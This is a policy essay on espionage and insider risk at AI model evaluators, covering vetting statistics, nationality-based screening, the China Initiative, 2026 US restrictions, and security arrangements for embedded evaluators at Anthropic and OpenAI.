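An employer also needs someone who can put separate facts together. INSA's *Legal Hurdles to Insider Threat Information Sharing* (2020) describes the contractor who used a valid badge to enter the Washington Navy Yard in 2013 and killed 12 people there. The official review found that single facts about him meant little but together formed a disturbing pattern. At an evaluator, a manager might know that someone had become resentful, and an engineer might know that the same person had downloaded old test results. Neither fact is alarming alone, and nobody will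 connect them unless the manager and the engineer talk.

### Why most flags are false

Foreign agents are so rare that even a fairly good screen will flag many more loyal people than agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of 10,000 people are agents, and that a screen catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 3 agents and about 200 loyal people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
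|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Everyone else | About 200 | About 9,795 | 9,995 |
| Total | About 203 | About 9,797 | 10,000 |

Of the 203 people flagged, only three, or about 1.5%, are agents. An employer that dismissed everyone flagged would lose about 67 loyal people for each agent it removed and would still have two agents on staff.

At an evaluator with 60 staff, the same screen would wrongly flag about one person. It would have about a 1.8% chance of catching a real agent there, so about 55 evaluators of that size would have to use it to catch one on average. A clean result lowers the chance that a given person is an agent from an already low 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 4,900, but it doesn't show that the staff are safe.

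The result depends heavily on how common agents are. If a foreign intelligence service had targeted these organisations so heavily that 1% of people were agents, 60 of the 258 flags (about 23%) would be correct. A second check also helps. Suppose interviews cleared 90% of the loyal people flagged in the original example, but only 20% of the flagged agents. About 22 people would remain under suspicion, and about one in nine would be an agent. A one-in-nine chance is a reason to look further at someone before giving them access, but it is weak grounds for an accusation.

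### Why vetting can still be worthwhile

The example understates the value of vetting because it counts only agents who apply and get caught. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has ten people it could plant, and seven have a history that a check would probably expose. If the service knows about the check, it will send one of the other three or nobody. The evaluator would never see the seven, so its count of flags wouldn't include them. Nobody can measure this deterrence well, and the service could respond by recruiting someone who had already passed the check.

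Vetting is also much better at finding false identities than hidden loyalties, because an employer can test whether a person is who they claim to be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 10,000 applicants for remote jobs are impostors, and that an in-person check of documents and faces catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The check would flag about 57 people, of whom about 47 would be impostors. Since North Korea alone has placed thousands of remote workers, impostors may well be more common among remote applicants than trained spies. For an evaluator that hires contractors it has never met, this is probably the most valuable check for the money.

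Financial checks can also prompt help rather than suspicion. Herbig describes a pattern in which a personal problem builds up for months until another event, such as a new lawyer's bill during a divorce, leads the person to turn to espionage. An immediate financial crisis seems to have been the trigger for 16 of the 209. An evaluator that learned early about an employee's debts could offer a salary advance or pay for financial advice. Most people in debt would never sell a secret, so this would mainly help loyal staff. Employees would also be more likely to mention money problems if they didn't lose their access for doing so.

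## Does international staffing raise the risk?

International staffing raises the risk when it gives a foreign government leverage over someone with access to secrets, such as an employee who has a parent in Tehran or owns a flat in Shanghai. Nationality alone doesn't reliably show who is under such pressure. Small evaluators probably hire from much the same pool as labs, but they have fewer options when an employee comes under pressure or a government restricts foreigners' access.

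### Where AI researchers come from

Most estimates of researchers' origins are based on where they took their first degree, because conference papers don't list citizenship. The usual source is a dataset from the Paulson Institute, a US think tank, which samples authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In its 2019 data, about 31% of researchers at US institutions had first degrees from the United States, 27% from China, and 11% each from India and Europe, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025).

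By 2022, China had caught up with the United States as a source of top AI researchers at US organisations. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the share with Chinese first degrees at 38%. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* puts the combined share with American or Chinese first degrees at 75%, which leaves about 37% with American ones. A broader estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad.

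These figures overstate how many researchers are foreign nationals. Someone who left Beijing at 22 and became a US citizen at 35 still counts as Chinese in the conference data. The data also combine university and company researchers, most of whom have never worked on a frontier model.

More recent figures suggest that most researchers already in the United States stay, but that fewer are moving there. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked at US institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. But according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. About two-thirds of the 2025 NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China, up from about a third in 2019. Nine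 of the ten universities that educated the most authors at the 2025 conference were Chinese, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

Labs don't publish the nationalities of their staff. In April, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset", according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). She estimated that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not US citizens and that some were Chinese citizens, according to Infobae's Spanish version of the article, *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026).

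Government evaluators have the clearest rules on nationality. The US government's CAISI, which now calls itself CAISSI, employs only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. UK AISI follows the British civil service's nationality rules, which admit British, Irish, and many Commonwealth and European citizens. Judging by their locations, METR, which is based in California, and Apollo, which has offices in London and San Francisco, probably both employ people from several countries.

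### The case for concern

A foreign government can more easily threaten employees who have ties to its country. Its officials can put pressure on an engineer by visiting parents who live there, and they may also be able to freeze the engineer's bank account or refuse to renew a passport.

Such threats are harder to report for employees whose visas depend on their jobs. Someone on a US H-1B work visa who loses their job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. An evaluator's employee might therefore fear that they could lose their job and their right to stay in the US if they report a threat. They could then have to return to the country that made it.

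Students and visiting researchers face a newer uncertainty about how long they can stay in the US. McKenzie and Taylor (2026), in *FYI science policy news*, describe a rule that, from 15 September 2026, limits student and exchange visas to four years, which is shorter than many doctorates. AIP's *The Week of August 24, 2026* (2026) reports that universities, unions and other groups have challenged the rule in court. A doctoral student waiting for an extension has a good reason not to report a suspicious approach.

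The laws of a staff member's home country are another worry. In June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited China's National Intelligence Law when they urged the US government to restrict Chinese nationals' access to its national laboratories. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits to the laboratories in fiscal year 2025. The senators called this a "systemic exposure" and have introduced the GATE Act, a bill to limit access for people from adversary countries. The number of visits measures opportunity for theft, not theft itself, but a foreign intelligence service would need help from only a few of those visitors.

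Alfozan's arrest at OpenAI prompted similar arguments about AI companies. Infobae reports that the investor Shaun Maguire accused Silicon Valley of being extremely naive about foreign espionage, and that he and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argued for hiring US citizens. Chris McGuire, a former member of President Biden's National Security Council, thinks that AI is too powerful for countries other than the United States and China to ignore, and that stealing it is their quickest and cheapest way to advance. If he is right, a list of two or three hostile countries would miss many of the governments that might apply pressure.

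According to press reports in March 2026, the Pentagon told a court that Anthropic's foreign employees, including Chinese nationals, added to the security risk of relying on the company. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute mainly about the company's limits on military use of its models. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The ruling is poor evidence that Anthropic's foreign staff are a danger, because courts usually defer to the government on national security and the designation did not depend solely on the argument about foreign employees.

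Historical counts of spies offer better support for the concern. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, Nowrasteh (2021) identified 1,485 people who spied in the United States for governments or companies between 1990 and 2019. About 60% were born abroad, several times the foreign-born share of the population. Some of the difference may reflect where investigators looked, and the count includes commercial cases unlike any an evaluator would face. But I doubt these problems explain all of such a large gap.

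### The case against judging by nationality

Espionage can be more common in one group than in others and still be very rare. More than 250,000 Chinese students were enrolled at US universities in the 2024–25 academic year, and hardly any of them appear in espionage cases. Many approaches never become public, but even if there were 20 times as many agents as are known, the great majority of Chinese students would not be agents.

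Suppose that in the previous section's example of 10,000 people, five of them agents, 1,500 people come from countries of concern, and each is ten times as likely as anyone else to be an agent. On average, about 3.2 of the five agents would come from the 1,500 and 1.8 from the rest. An employer that used nationality as a screen and excluded all 1,500 would turn away about 470 loyal people for each agent it kept out. The imperfect screen in the earlier example flagged only about 67 loyal people for each agent it caught, and a second check could clear most of them, whereas applicants rejected for their nationality get no second check.

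The employer would also still have nearly two agents on its staff, and the foreign intelligence service would respond to the ban by recruiting more citizens. There are many precedents, since all 209 people in Herbig's study were Americans. The study left foreigners out, so it can't be used to compare them with citizens, but it does show that a service with money or a cause to offer can recruit citizens.

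Intelligence services also target people for their access. US officials suspect that Chinese intelligence targeted Jensen Huang, a US citizen who has run Nvidia for more than 30 years. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he got his job back 11 days after resigning. The suspicion is unproven, but a policy of hiring only citizens would not have excluded him.

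Nationality is also a poor measure of a foreign government's leverage over someone. A US citizen born in Wuhan may be close to their mother there, while a Chinese citizen who moved to Canada as a baby may have no close relatives left in China. An evaluator born in Manchester may have a partner whose parents live in Moscow. A rule based on nationality would restrict the second person and miss the other two. To find out whom a foreign government could threaten, employers have to ask everyone about relatives and property.

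Excluding international staff can harm security as well as research. A well-known example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, US officials accused him of being a communist, withdrew his clearance and held him under partial house arrest. He left for China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile programme. The United States never proved that he was a spy, and it lost far more than it could have gained by removing him.

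Modern AI researchers also take their knowledge with them when they leave. A Hoover Institution study of 356 authors of papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek found that most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. Sheehan and Zhuang found that most stay, but the two findings are compatible because the Hoover study looked only at people who had ended up at a Chinese company. More than half of the 356 had never held a post outside China, so excluding Chinese researchers from US institutions would not have stopped DeepSeek from finding capable staff.

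The US government has taken conflicting positions on foreign experts. Its 2025 National Security Strategy claimed that global talent undercuts American workers, but a White House science strategy in August 2026 promised to attract and retain foreign experts in fields important to national security (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*).

### The China Initiative

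The United States has tried a security programme focused on one country. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft by China. The department also asked prosecutors to look for researchers at universities and laboratories who were passing technology to the Chinese state.

The Initiative caught some spies, and the department counted the case against Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who pursued the GE Aviation engineer, among its successes. But in many of its cases against academics, prosecutors accused researchers of hiding Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for US grants, which can be fraud but is not espionage.

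Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in *The US Crackdown on Chinese Economic Espionage Is a Mess*, compiled 77 cases with more than 150 defendants for MIT Technology Review. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by the end of 2021. That figure understates the strength of the cases, because some were still pending and many defendants lived abroad and may never face a US court.

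Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. Chen was born in China and had become a US citizen. Prosecutors accused him of concealing Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy, which funded some of his research. They dropped all the charges a year later, before trial, after department officials told them that the application form did not require Chen to disclose the affiliations.

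The case of Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee and a Canadian citizen born in China, went as far as trial. Prosecutors charged him in February 2020 with hiding from NASA a part-time post at a Beijing university. According to press reports of the trial, FBI agents had followed Hu and his son, and an agent admitted giving the University of Tennessee false information that linked Hu to China's military. The jury could not agree on a verdict. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Hu, finding no adequate evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA. The University of Tennessee had already dismissed him but later gave him his job back.

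The Justice Department ended the Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said he had found no evidence of bias in the prosecutions but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

Two surveys measured the fear. Lee and Li (2021) surveyed 1,949 scientists at US universities for the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. About 42% of the scientists of Chinese descent felt that the US government had racially profiled them, compared with about 9% of the others. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 academics of Chinese descent, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving.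 Worried people may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

Scientists who think about leaving don't always leave. Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions estimated in 2024 that departures of US-based scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the Initiative began, with most of them going to China. The Initiative can't be the only cause, since the pandemic and better jobs in China came at the same time. AI researchers may be less inclined to leave than other scientists, as 87 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 stayed throughout the period.

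The Initiative's most important effect on evaluators may be to discourage reporting. The FBI wants researchers to call when a stranger offers them money for information. A Chinese-born evaluator who remembers Hu's case might reasonably worry that calling would get them investigated. If so, the Initiative made it harder to detect the recruitment it was meant to prevent. No one seems to have surveyed evaluators about this, so it remains an inference from the fear that other scientists reported.

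### New restrictions in 2026

The recent restrictions closest to an AI evaluator were at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In early 2026, managers began telling foreign researchers that they could stay for no more than three years, including time already spent there. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reports that a laboratory director confirmed the limit at a staff meeting on 4 February. Reviews were to start in March with people from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to reach people from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand by the end of the year.

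NIST did not at first put its three-year limit on international researchers in writing. Sources there told Boulder Reporting Lab (*At Boulder’s NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears*, 2026) that the limit could force out hundreds of scientists and amounted to a ban on foreign doctoral students, whose degrees take five to seven years. Some researchers believed it also covered permanent residents.

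NIST then appeared to back down. On 6 March its acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told researchers by email that there was no ban on any nationality and no "mandated time limit or cap", but that NIST was still reviewing its security rules. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that NIST had not restored the contracts it had already shortened, and that some foreign researchers were leaving anyway. NIST therefore has no confirmed three-year limit on foreign researchers, but the matter is not settled.

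The limit would not have affected CAISI's own employees, because they must be US citizens. It could have affected CAISI's use of guest researchers, since NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements among the ways to get involved. An agency that hires only citizens has a smaller pool of experts, and guests are one way to add expertise it lacks.

A separate order in June 2026 affected private evaluators more directly. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person, anywhere, use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but it could impose similar ones on another model.

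By its terms, the order covered UK AISI's British staff and Apollo's British employees in London, whom no one had accused of anything. It would not have covered Ding or Alfozan, the lab employees in the best-known US prosecutions, because US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021 and Alfozan in 2020, both before the conduct for which prosecutors charged them.

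The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much US university research, has restricted collaborators by employer instead. In July 2026 it announced that grant money could not pay for research with organisations on US government restricted lists, or with their employees, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*. The rule would exclude a German employed by a listed company but not a Chinese scientist at an unlisted university. This is easier to defend than a rule about birthplace, because a listed employer can give its staff orders. Universities and scientific societies still object to parts of NSF's approach. McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, reports that NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals by December but still faced calls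 to revise its security policies.

### Rules tied to access

Just Security proposes a middle course that matches the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could do. Most lab employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government restricted lists. People who query unreleased models, or test whether those models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, would get a deeper review of their foreign ties. The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would face the strictest checks, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing review.

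Under this scheme, most outside evaluators would fall into the middle group. An evaluator who receives a version of the model without safeguards might belong in the top group, because they already have what an employee would get by switching the safeguards off. A lab that applied the scheme consistently would vet that evaluator more deeply than most of its own staff.

The review of foreign ties borrows from US arms-export rules, which for some transfers let an employer check for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, business interests, or continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals. Checking contacts is better than checking passports because it would identify a British evaluator with in-laws in Moscow. But almost anyone with family in China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, so an employer that refuses access over every such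 contact will exclude much the same people as a nationality rule would.

A lot therefore depends on how the employer uses the answers. If an evaluator learns that a tester's parents live in Wuhan, it could take the tester off sensitive work, or it could agree a plan with them. The plan might include telling one named person about any contact from officials, taking a clean laptop on visits home, and giving up account access before the trip. The second approach gives the tester a reason to answer honestly. It also has a practical advantage over exclusion, because the tester can truthfully tell an official that they have no current access to files.

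For staff on visas, a promise that they can report threats without losing their jobs would also need to cover visa sponsorship. The employer could offer them an immigration lawyer who doesn't report to their manager. If staff distrust the police or the FBI, they could first speak to a colleague or someone at the lab who has handled such reports before. These measures would not protect relatives abroad.

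Government help might make the checks deeper but harder to challenge. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed US defence and intelligence agencies to offer AI companies assistance that may include personnel vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive intelligence and give labs only a recommendation about access. That would solve a problem raised by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He told senators that a California law on background reports can deter companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates have a right to see the results. But Hu's university also relied on what the government told it. An evaluator that rejected someone on a secret recommendation would have no way to tell if it was wrong.

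Some rules would still depend on nationality. US arms-export policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so according to Just Security, labs may have to exclude them from certain tests designed to elicit information about weapons. It argues that Chinese nationals should keep their access to models in general.

### Do small evaluators differ from labs?

The main ways of applying pressure, such as threatening someone's parents, work equally well on staff at evaluators and at labs. If evaluators and labs hire from the same universities, the share of staff with relatives within reach of a hostile government is probably similar.

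The number of people a foreign intelligence service can choose from depends more on the size of the group than on where its members come from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of staff everywhere have relatives through whom the service could threaten them. A five-person test team would have a 67% chance of including at least one such person, while 100 lab employees who knew the same secret would include about 20. Even if the evaluator's share were 40%, the team would have only two on average. An evaluator's international staff would therefore have to be far more exposed than a lab's to make the evaluator the better place to look.

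Evaluators seem less able than labs to cope with restrictions on what staff can work on. A lab that has to keep a Chinese engineer away from weapons tests can move the engineer to one of its hundreds of other projects. A ten-person evaluator that specialises in those tests may have no other work to offer and have to dismiss the engineer. It would then lose a tenth of its staff, and perhaps the only person who speaks Chinese well enough to test a model's safeguards in that language.

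Immigration costs also weigh more on a small employer. In September 2025 the US government announced a $100,000 charge for many new H-1B petitions. A frontier lab could pay that easily, but a nonprofit might struggle to. The government's offer of vetting help went to AI companies, and it is unclear whether it extends to the nonprofits that test their models. An evaluator that lacks this help, or has no lawyer who knows export rules, may find it simplest to stop hiring foreigners. It would then have fewer experts to choose from, and foreign intelligence services could still recruit its citizen employees as easily as before.

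## Which measures reduce the risk, and what do they cost evaluation?

Reducing what can be stolen from an outside evaluator is usually more worthwhile than deepening background checks, because it works whether an insider hands over secrets willingly, gives in to a threat or loses a password. But it can't protect what people remember, so those who learn secrets need protection too. Most measures take some time away from testing or make it less independent, and a badly designed one could cause testing to miss more danger than the measure prevents.

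### Less to steal

When an evaluator only queries a closed model, the model already runs on the lab's servers. But the transcripts, attack scripts and draft reports, which an intelligence service would most want from an evaluator, are often stored elsewhere. The lab can host those as well, or bring the evaluators on site. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site testing because it gives the lab full control over what evaluators can access. They expect governments to resist compulsory visits by foreign evaluators for fear of espionage, but a lab can still invite them.

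Hosting an evaluation takes time from lab staff who know how to set up the safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a lab may have few such people or need them elsewhere. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. Hosting also has a drawback for the evaluator, whose test materials sit on computers run by the company it is testing. With the questions, the lab could train a model to do well on them, perhaps unintentionally.

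Hurel and colleagues also recommend no-export environments, in which the evaluator typically sees the screen of a remote computer but can't copy anything from it, and results leave only after a review. This would stop a planted contractor from taking a year's transcripts, but not from memorizing a jailbreak or photographing the screen. If the lab does the review, it decides which evidence of its own failures the evaluator may take away. A deadline for each review and a right to publish how often the lab refused would make that power harder to abuse.

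Secure hardware can keep a model's weights hidden even from someone who runs the model. One example is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner can't read. A lab could send an encrypted copy of a model to an evaluator's machine with this protection, and the evaluator could test the model without seeing the weights. The same protection on a lab's machines could let an evaluator run private tests there without revealing the questions.

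Tlaie and Farrell thought in 2025 that this was the most promising way to keep such inputs private, but it was not known whether the hardware could handle models with billions of parameters. The most capable attackers might also work out secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Charnock and colleagues add that secure enclaves, a form of this technology, still need every party to be online at once. The bigger limit for most evaluators is that the hardware protects weights they never receive, but not the jailbreaks they discover. The hardware is worth using mainly where it would persuade a lab to grant white-box access that it would otherwise refuse.

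Expiring credentials interfere much less with evaluation. Suppose an evaluator tests six models a year and needs each account for two weeks. Someone who steals the evaluator's passwords on a random day will usually find no working account if every account closes on time, but will find six if each stays open for a year. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry, searches for dormant accounts, and connections that reach only the model under test.

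Once access expires, an evaluator can no longer repeat an experiment if someone questions the result. Charnock and colleagues consider lasting access to the same version of a model important for replication. A lab could reduce the security risk and still allow replication by closing the account and promising to reopen it within a day or two on request.

Splitting knowledge among staff weakens an evaluation more than it seems to. Suppose a manager divides six people who are attacking a model's safeguards into two groups of three that don't share results. An insider can leak only about half of what the team finds, but the number of pairs of colleagues who can compare notes falls from 15 to six, and some jailbreaks come from combining two people's half-successful ideas. It is probably better to let the team work together and restrict the finished jailbreaks to the few people who must report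 them.

The best protection against a leaked jailbreak is to fix the flaw quickly, because the jailbreak loses most of its value once the lab has done so. Evaluators can help by reporting flaws as they find them rather than in a final report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is reasonable for a working attack, but it needs a limit because a lab could also use it to hold back bad news.

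Labs also began setting rules for evaluators' test environments after the incidents of summer 2026. According to a blog post by Kelly of the software vendor Waxell, Anthropic now expects evaluators to run tests in an isolated environment that can connect only to the model, and to keep access keys outside it. The rules are meant to contain AI agents, but they would also help against a thief who broke into the environment looking for a key.

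### Better-protected people

Hurel and colleagues make the lab and the evaluator jointly responsible for screening personnel, and would have the contract require a security assessment before access. The lab could ask whether each tester has passed an identity check, who can approve a new account, and how fast the evaluator can cut someone off. These answers would be more useful than a figure for total security spending, but they would go out of date, so the lab should ask again when the people on the test change.

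Preparing staff for a security incident is a comparatively small burden. Tlaie and Farrell describe training for auditors in other industries that includes real cases of mishandled information, simulated breaches, and a clear way to report suspected leaks. An evaluator could add a simulated consulting offer, since its staff are more likely to receive such an offer than to encounter a burglar.

Small evaluators could also share a security team. Three specialists at about $250,000 a year each, the middle of the range Apollo advertised, would cost $750,000 a year. Ten evaluators sharing the team would each pay $75,000, less than a third of the cost of one specialist. The team could run the same identity checks for everyone, interview staff about foreign contacts, and investigate if someone downloaded files they didn't need. It would get better at judging cases because it would handle more of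 them than any one evaluator.

A shared vetting team's files would record who at ten evaluators has debts, or a parent in a country that threatens people's relatives. A foreign intelligence service that stole the files could use them to choose whom to recruit. The theft of US clearance forms from the Office of Personnel Management shows the risk of keeping such answers in one place. The team could reduce that risk by deleting most answers after a decision and giving each evaluator only the result.

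In the United States, a shared vetting service would probably have to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers organisations that regularly assemble reports on people for others, including those that do so on a cooperative nonprofit basis. The service would then have to investigate disputed entries and take steps to keep its reports accurate, which would add to its costs.

Staff also need somewhere to report an approach by a foreign intelligence service without telling their manager or the lab. Aviation has a useful model. Since 1976, pilots and others have sent confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes their names and shares the lessons with the Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power. A reporting desk for evaluators could similarly be independent of both the labs and the evaluators, and pass on a description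 of the approach without saying who received it.

A shared desk would also make patterns easier to notice. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a fake foundation writes to two people at each of six evaluators, and each person has a 30% chance of reporting it. If reports stay within each evaluator, the chance that at least one evaluator receives two reports and sees that the offer was repeated is about 43%. If all reports go to one desk, the chance of noticing the repetition is about 91%. The exact figures would differ in practice, but pooling reports helps whenever an intelligence service tries the same story on several organisations.

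The desk couldn't promise complete secrecy, because a threat to someone's family may require the police, and a serious compromise may require the lab to close an account. It should explain those exceptions before the person begins their report. Otherwise, one employee losing access after an honest report could discourage everyone else from reporting.

Governments can help by describing the foreign-intelligence approaches they have seen. Britain's National Protective Security Authority already publishes free advice for start-ups and universities that evaluators could also use. But public advice has to leave out names and methods that would reveal how an agency learned of a case, so it helps more with security habits than with judging whether a particular foundation is genuine.

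The US government has disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments created in 2023 to bring prosecutors, investigators and export-control officials together against the theft of advanced technology. The Strike Force coordinated work on the case against Linwei Ding. An evaluator can still call the FBI, but the official who answers may know less about AI. The Strike Force pursued crimes and didn't vet private employers' staff, so its loss matters more after a theft than before one.

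### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House committing them to outside auditors or evaluators. Testers wanted evaluators inside the companies partly because tests just before release come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

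The two companies have since taken different approaches:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | "Employee-like" for METR | Models, code, data and monitoring records selected for each assessment |
| Publication | METR publishes the results of its risk assessments | Apollo publishes two reports, from which OpenAI may request redactions |

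Anthropic describes its programme in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors. Evaluators are meant to see that material and publish their conclusions. SecureBio works on biological risks, and Accenture is a large consultancy. At OpenAI, Transluce is examining the company's own alignment tests, while Goodfire studies the internal workings of models.

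Embedding evaluators in a lab changes what an intelligence service would target. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols. If the evaluators' notes stay there, a hacker who breaks into Apollo's network will find less, and OpenAI's security staff can watch for unusual downloads. But embedded evaluators learn much more than someone with a test login. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can study relevant code, data sets, training results and intermediate versions of models. A compromised team member would therefore be a risk inside the lab, and what they learned would still be useful after the four-month pilot.

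METR's work at both companies creates another risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who reviews several labs could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Such an evaluator would also be useful to an intelligence service, since one recruit might know where the monitoring fails at two labs. METR could use separate teams, but it has a small staff, and people who have seen both systems can more easily notice when one is worse.

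It is not publicly clear who runs background checks on embedded evaluators, or whether their employers' checks are enough for the labs. Debate about the programmes has focused on access and conflicts of interest. A simple rule would be to give anyone with an employee's access the same checks as that employee, including any repeat checks. The rule won't help much if the lab's own checks are shallow, but evaluators would at least not give foreign intelligence services an easier way into the lab than employees do.

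OpenAI controls contact between evaluators and staff quite tightly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it may suggest others for approval. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. These rules would make it harder for a disloyal evaluator to befriend the employees who know most about the weights, but OpenAI also learns which of its employees want to talk to an auditor.

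Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thinks they need to interview staff, who can point out what an evaluator has missed. I think OpenAI has the better security argument on Slack, because a general account could let an insider search for unfixed flaws far outside the assessment. The argument for restricting interviews is weaker. A log of who met whom would give the security team much of what it needs without giving managers a veto.

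The rules on publication are harder to justify as protection against spies. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz is glad that the assessments are happening but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised in September. In a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

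Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts great weight on Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right poses little security risk to OpenAI, because telling readers that Apollo couldn't interview a team doesn't reveal the team's secrets. Publishing these limits also exposes excessive restrictions, and that may be the best check on a lab that labels too much as sensitive.

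Unclear rules about contact can hurt employees as well. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a republished CNBC report, says that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Employees with that fear may also hesitate to tell security staff about a strange message from someone claiming to be an evaluator.

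Embedding more evaluators would improve coverage but also add people to protect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that METR's six embedded researchers can't audit a whole lab. If each evaluator had a 0.2% yearly risk of being compromised, the invented figure used earlier, a team of six would have about a 1.2% chance of including someone compromised in a given year, and a team of 60 about 11%. The lab of 1,000 employees in the same example had a chance of about 39%, so even with ten times as many evaluators, most of the risk would still come from the lab's own staff.

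### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers evaluators' security as well as checks on people near the model weights. Labs that sign it must normally use outside evaluators for their riskiest models. To qualify, an evaluator must have relevant expertise, appropriate information-security protocols, and an agreement to protect any confidential information it needs. A lab could reasonably read "appropriate" as including staff checks, or as meaning little more than strong passwords.

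The code also protects evaluators from some misuse of that discretion. Labs must publish their criteria for outside researchers who apply to test models after release. They must not retaliate against those researchers for publishing their findings, as long as the researchers avoid certain harmful conduct and follow the lab's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The same limit would suit embedded evaluators, who currently depend on the terms they negotiate.

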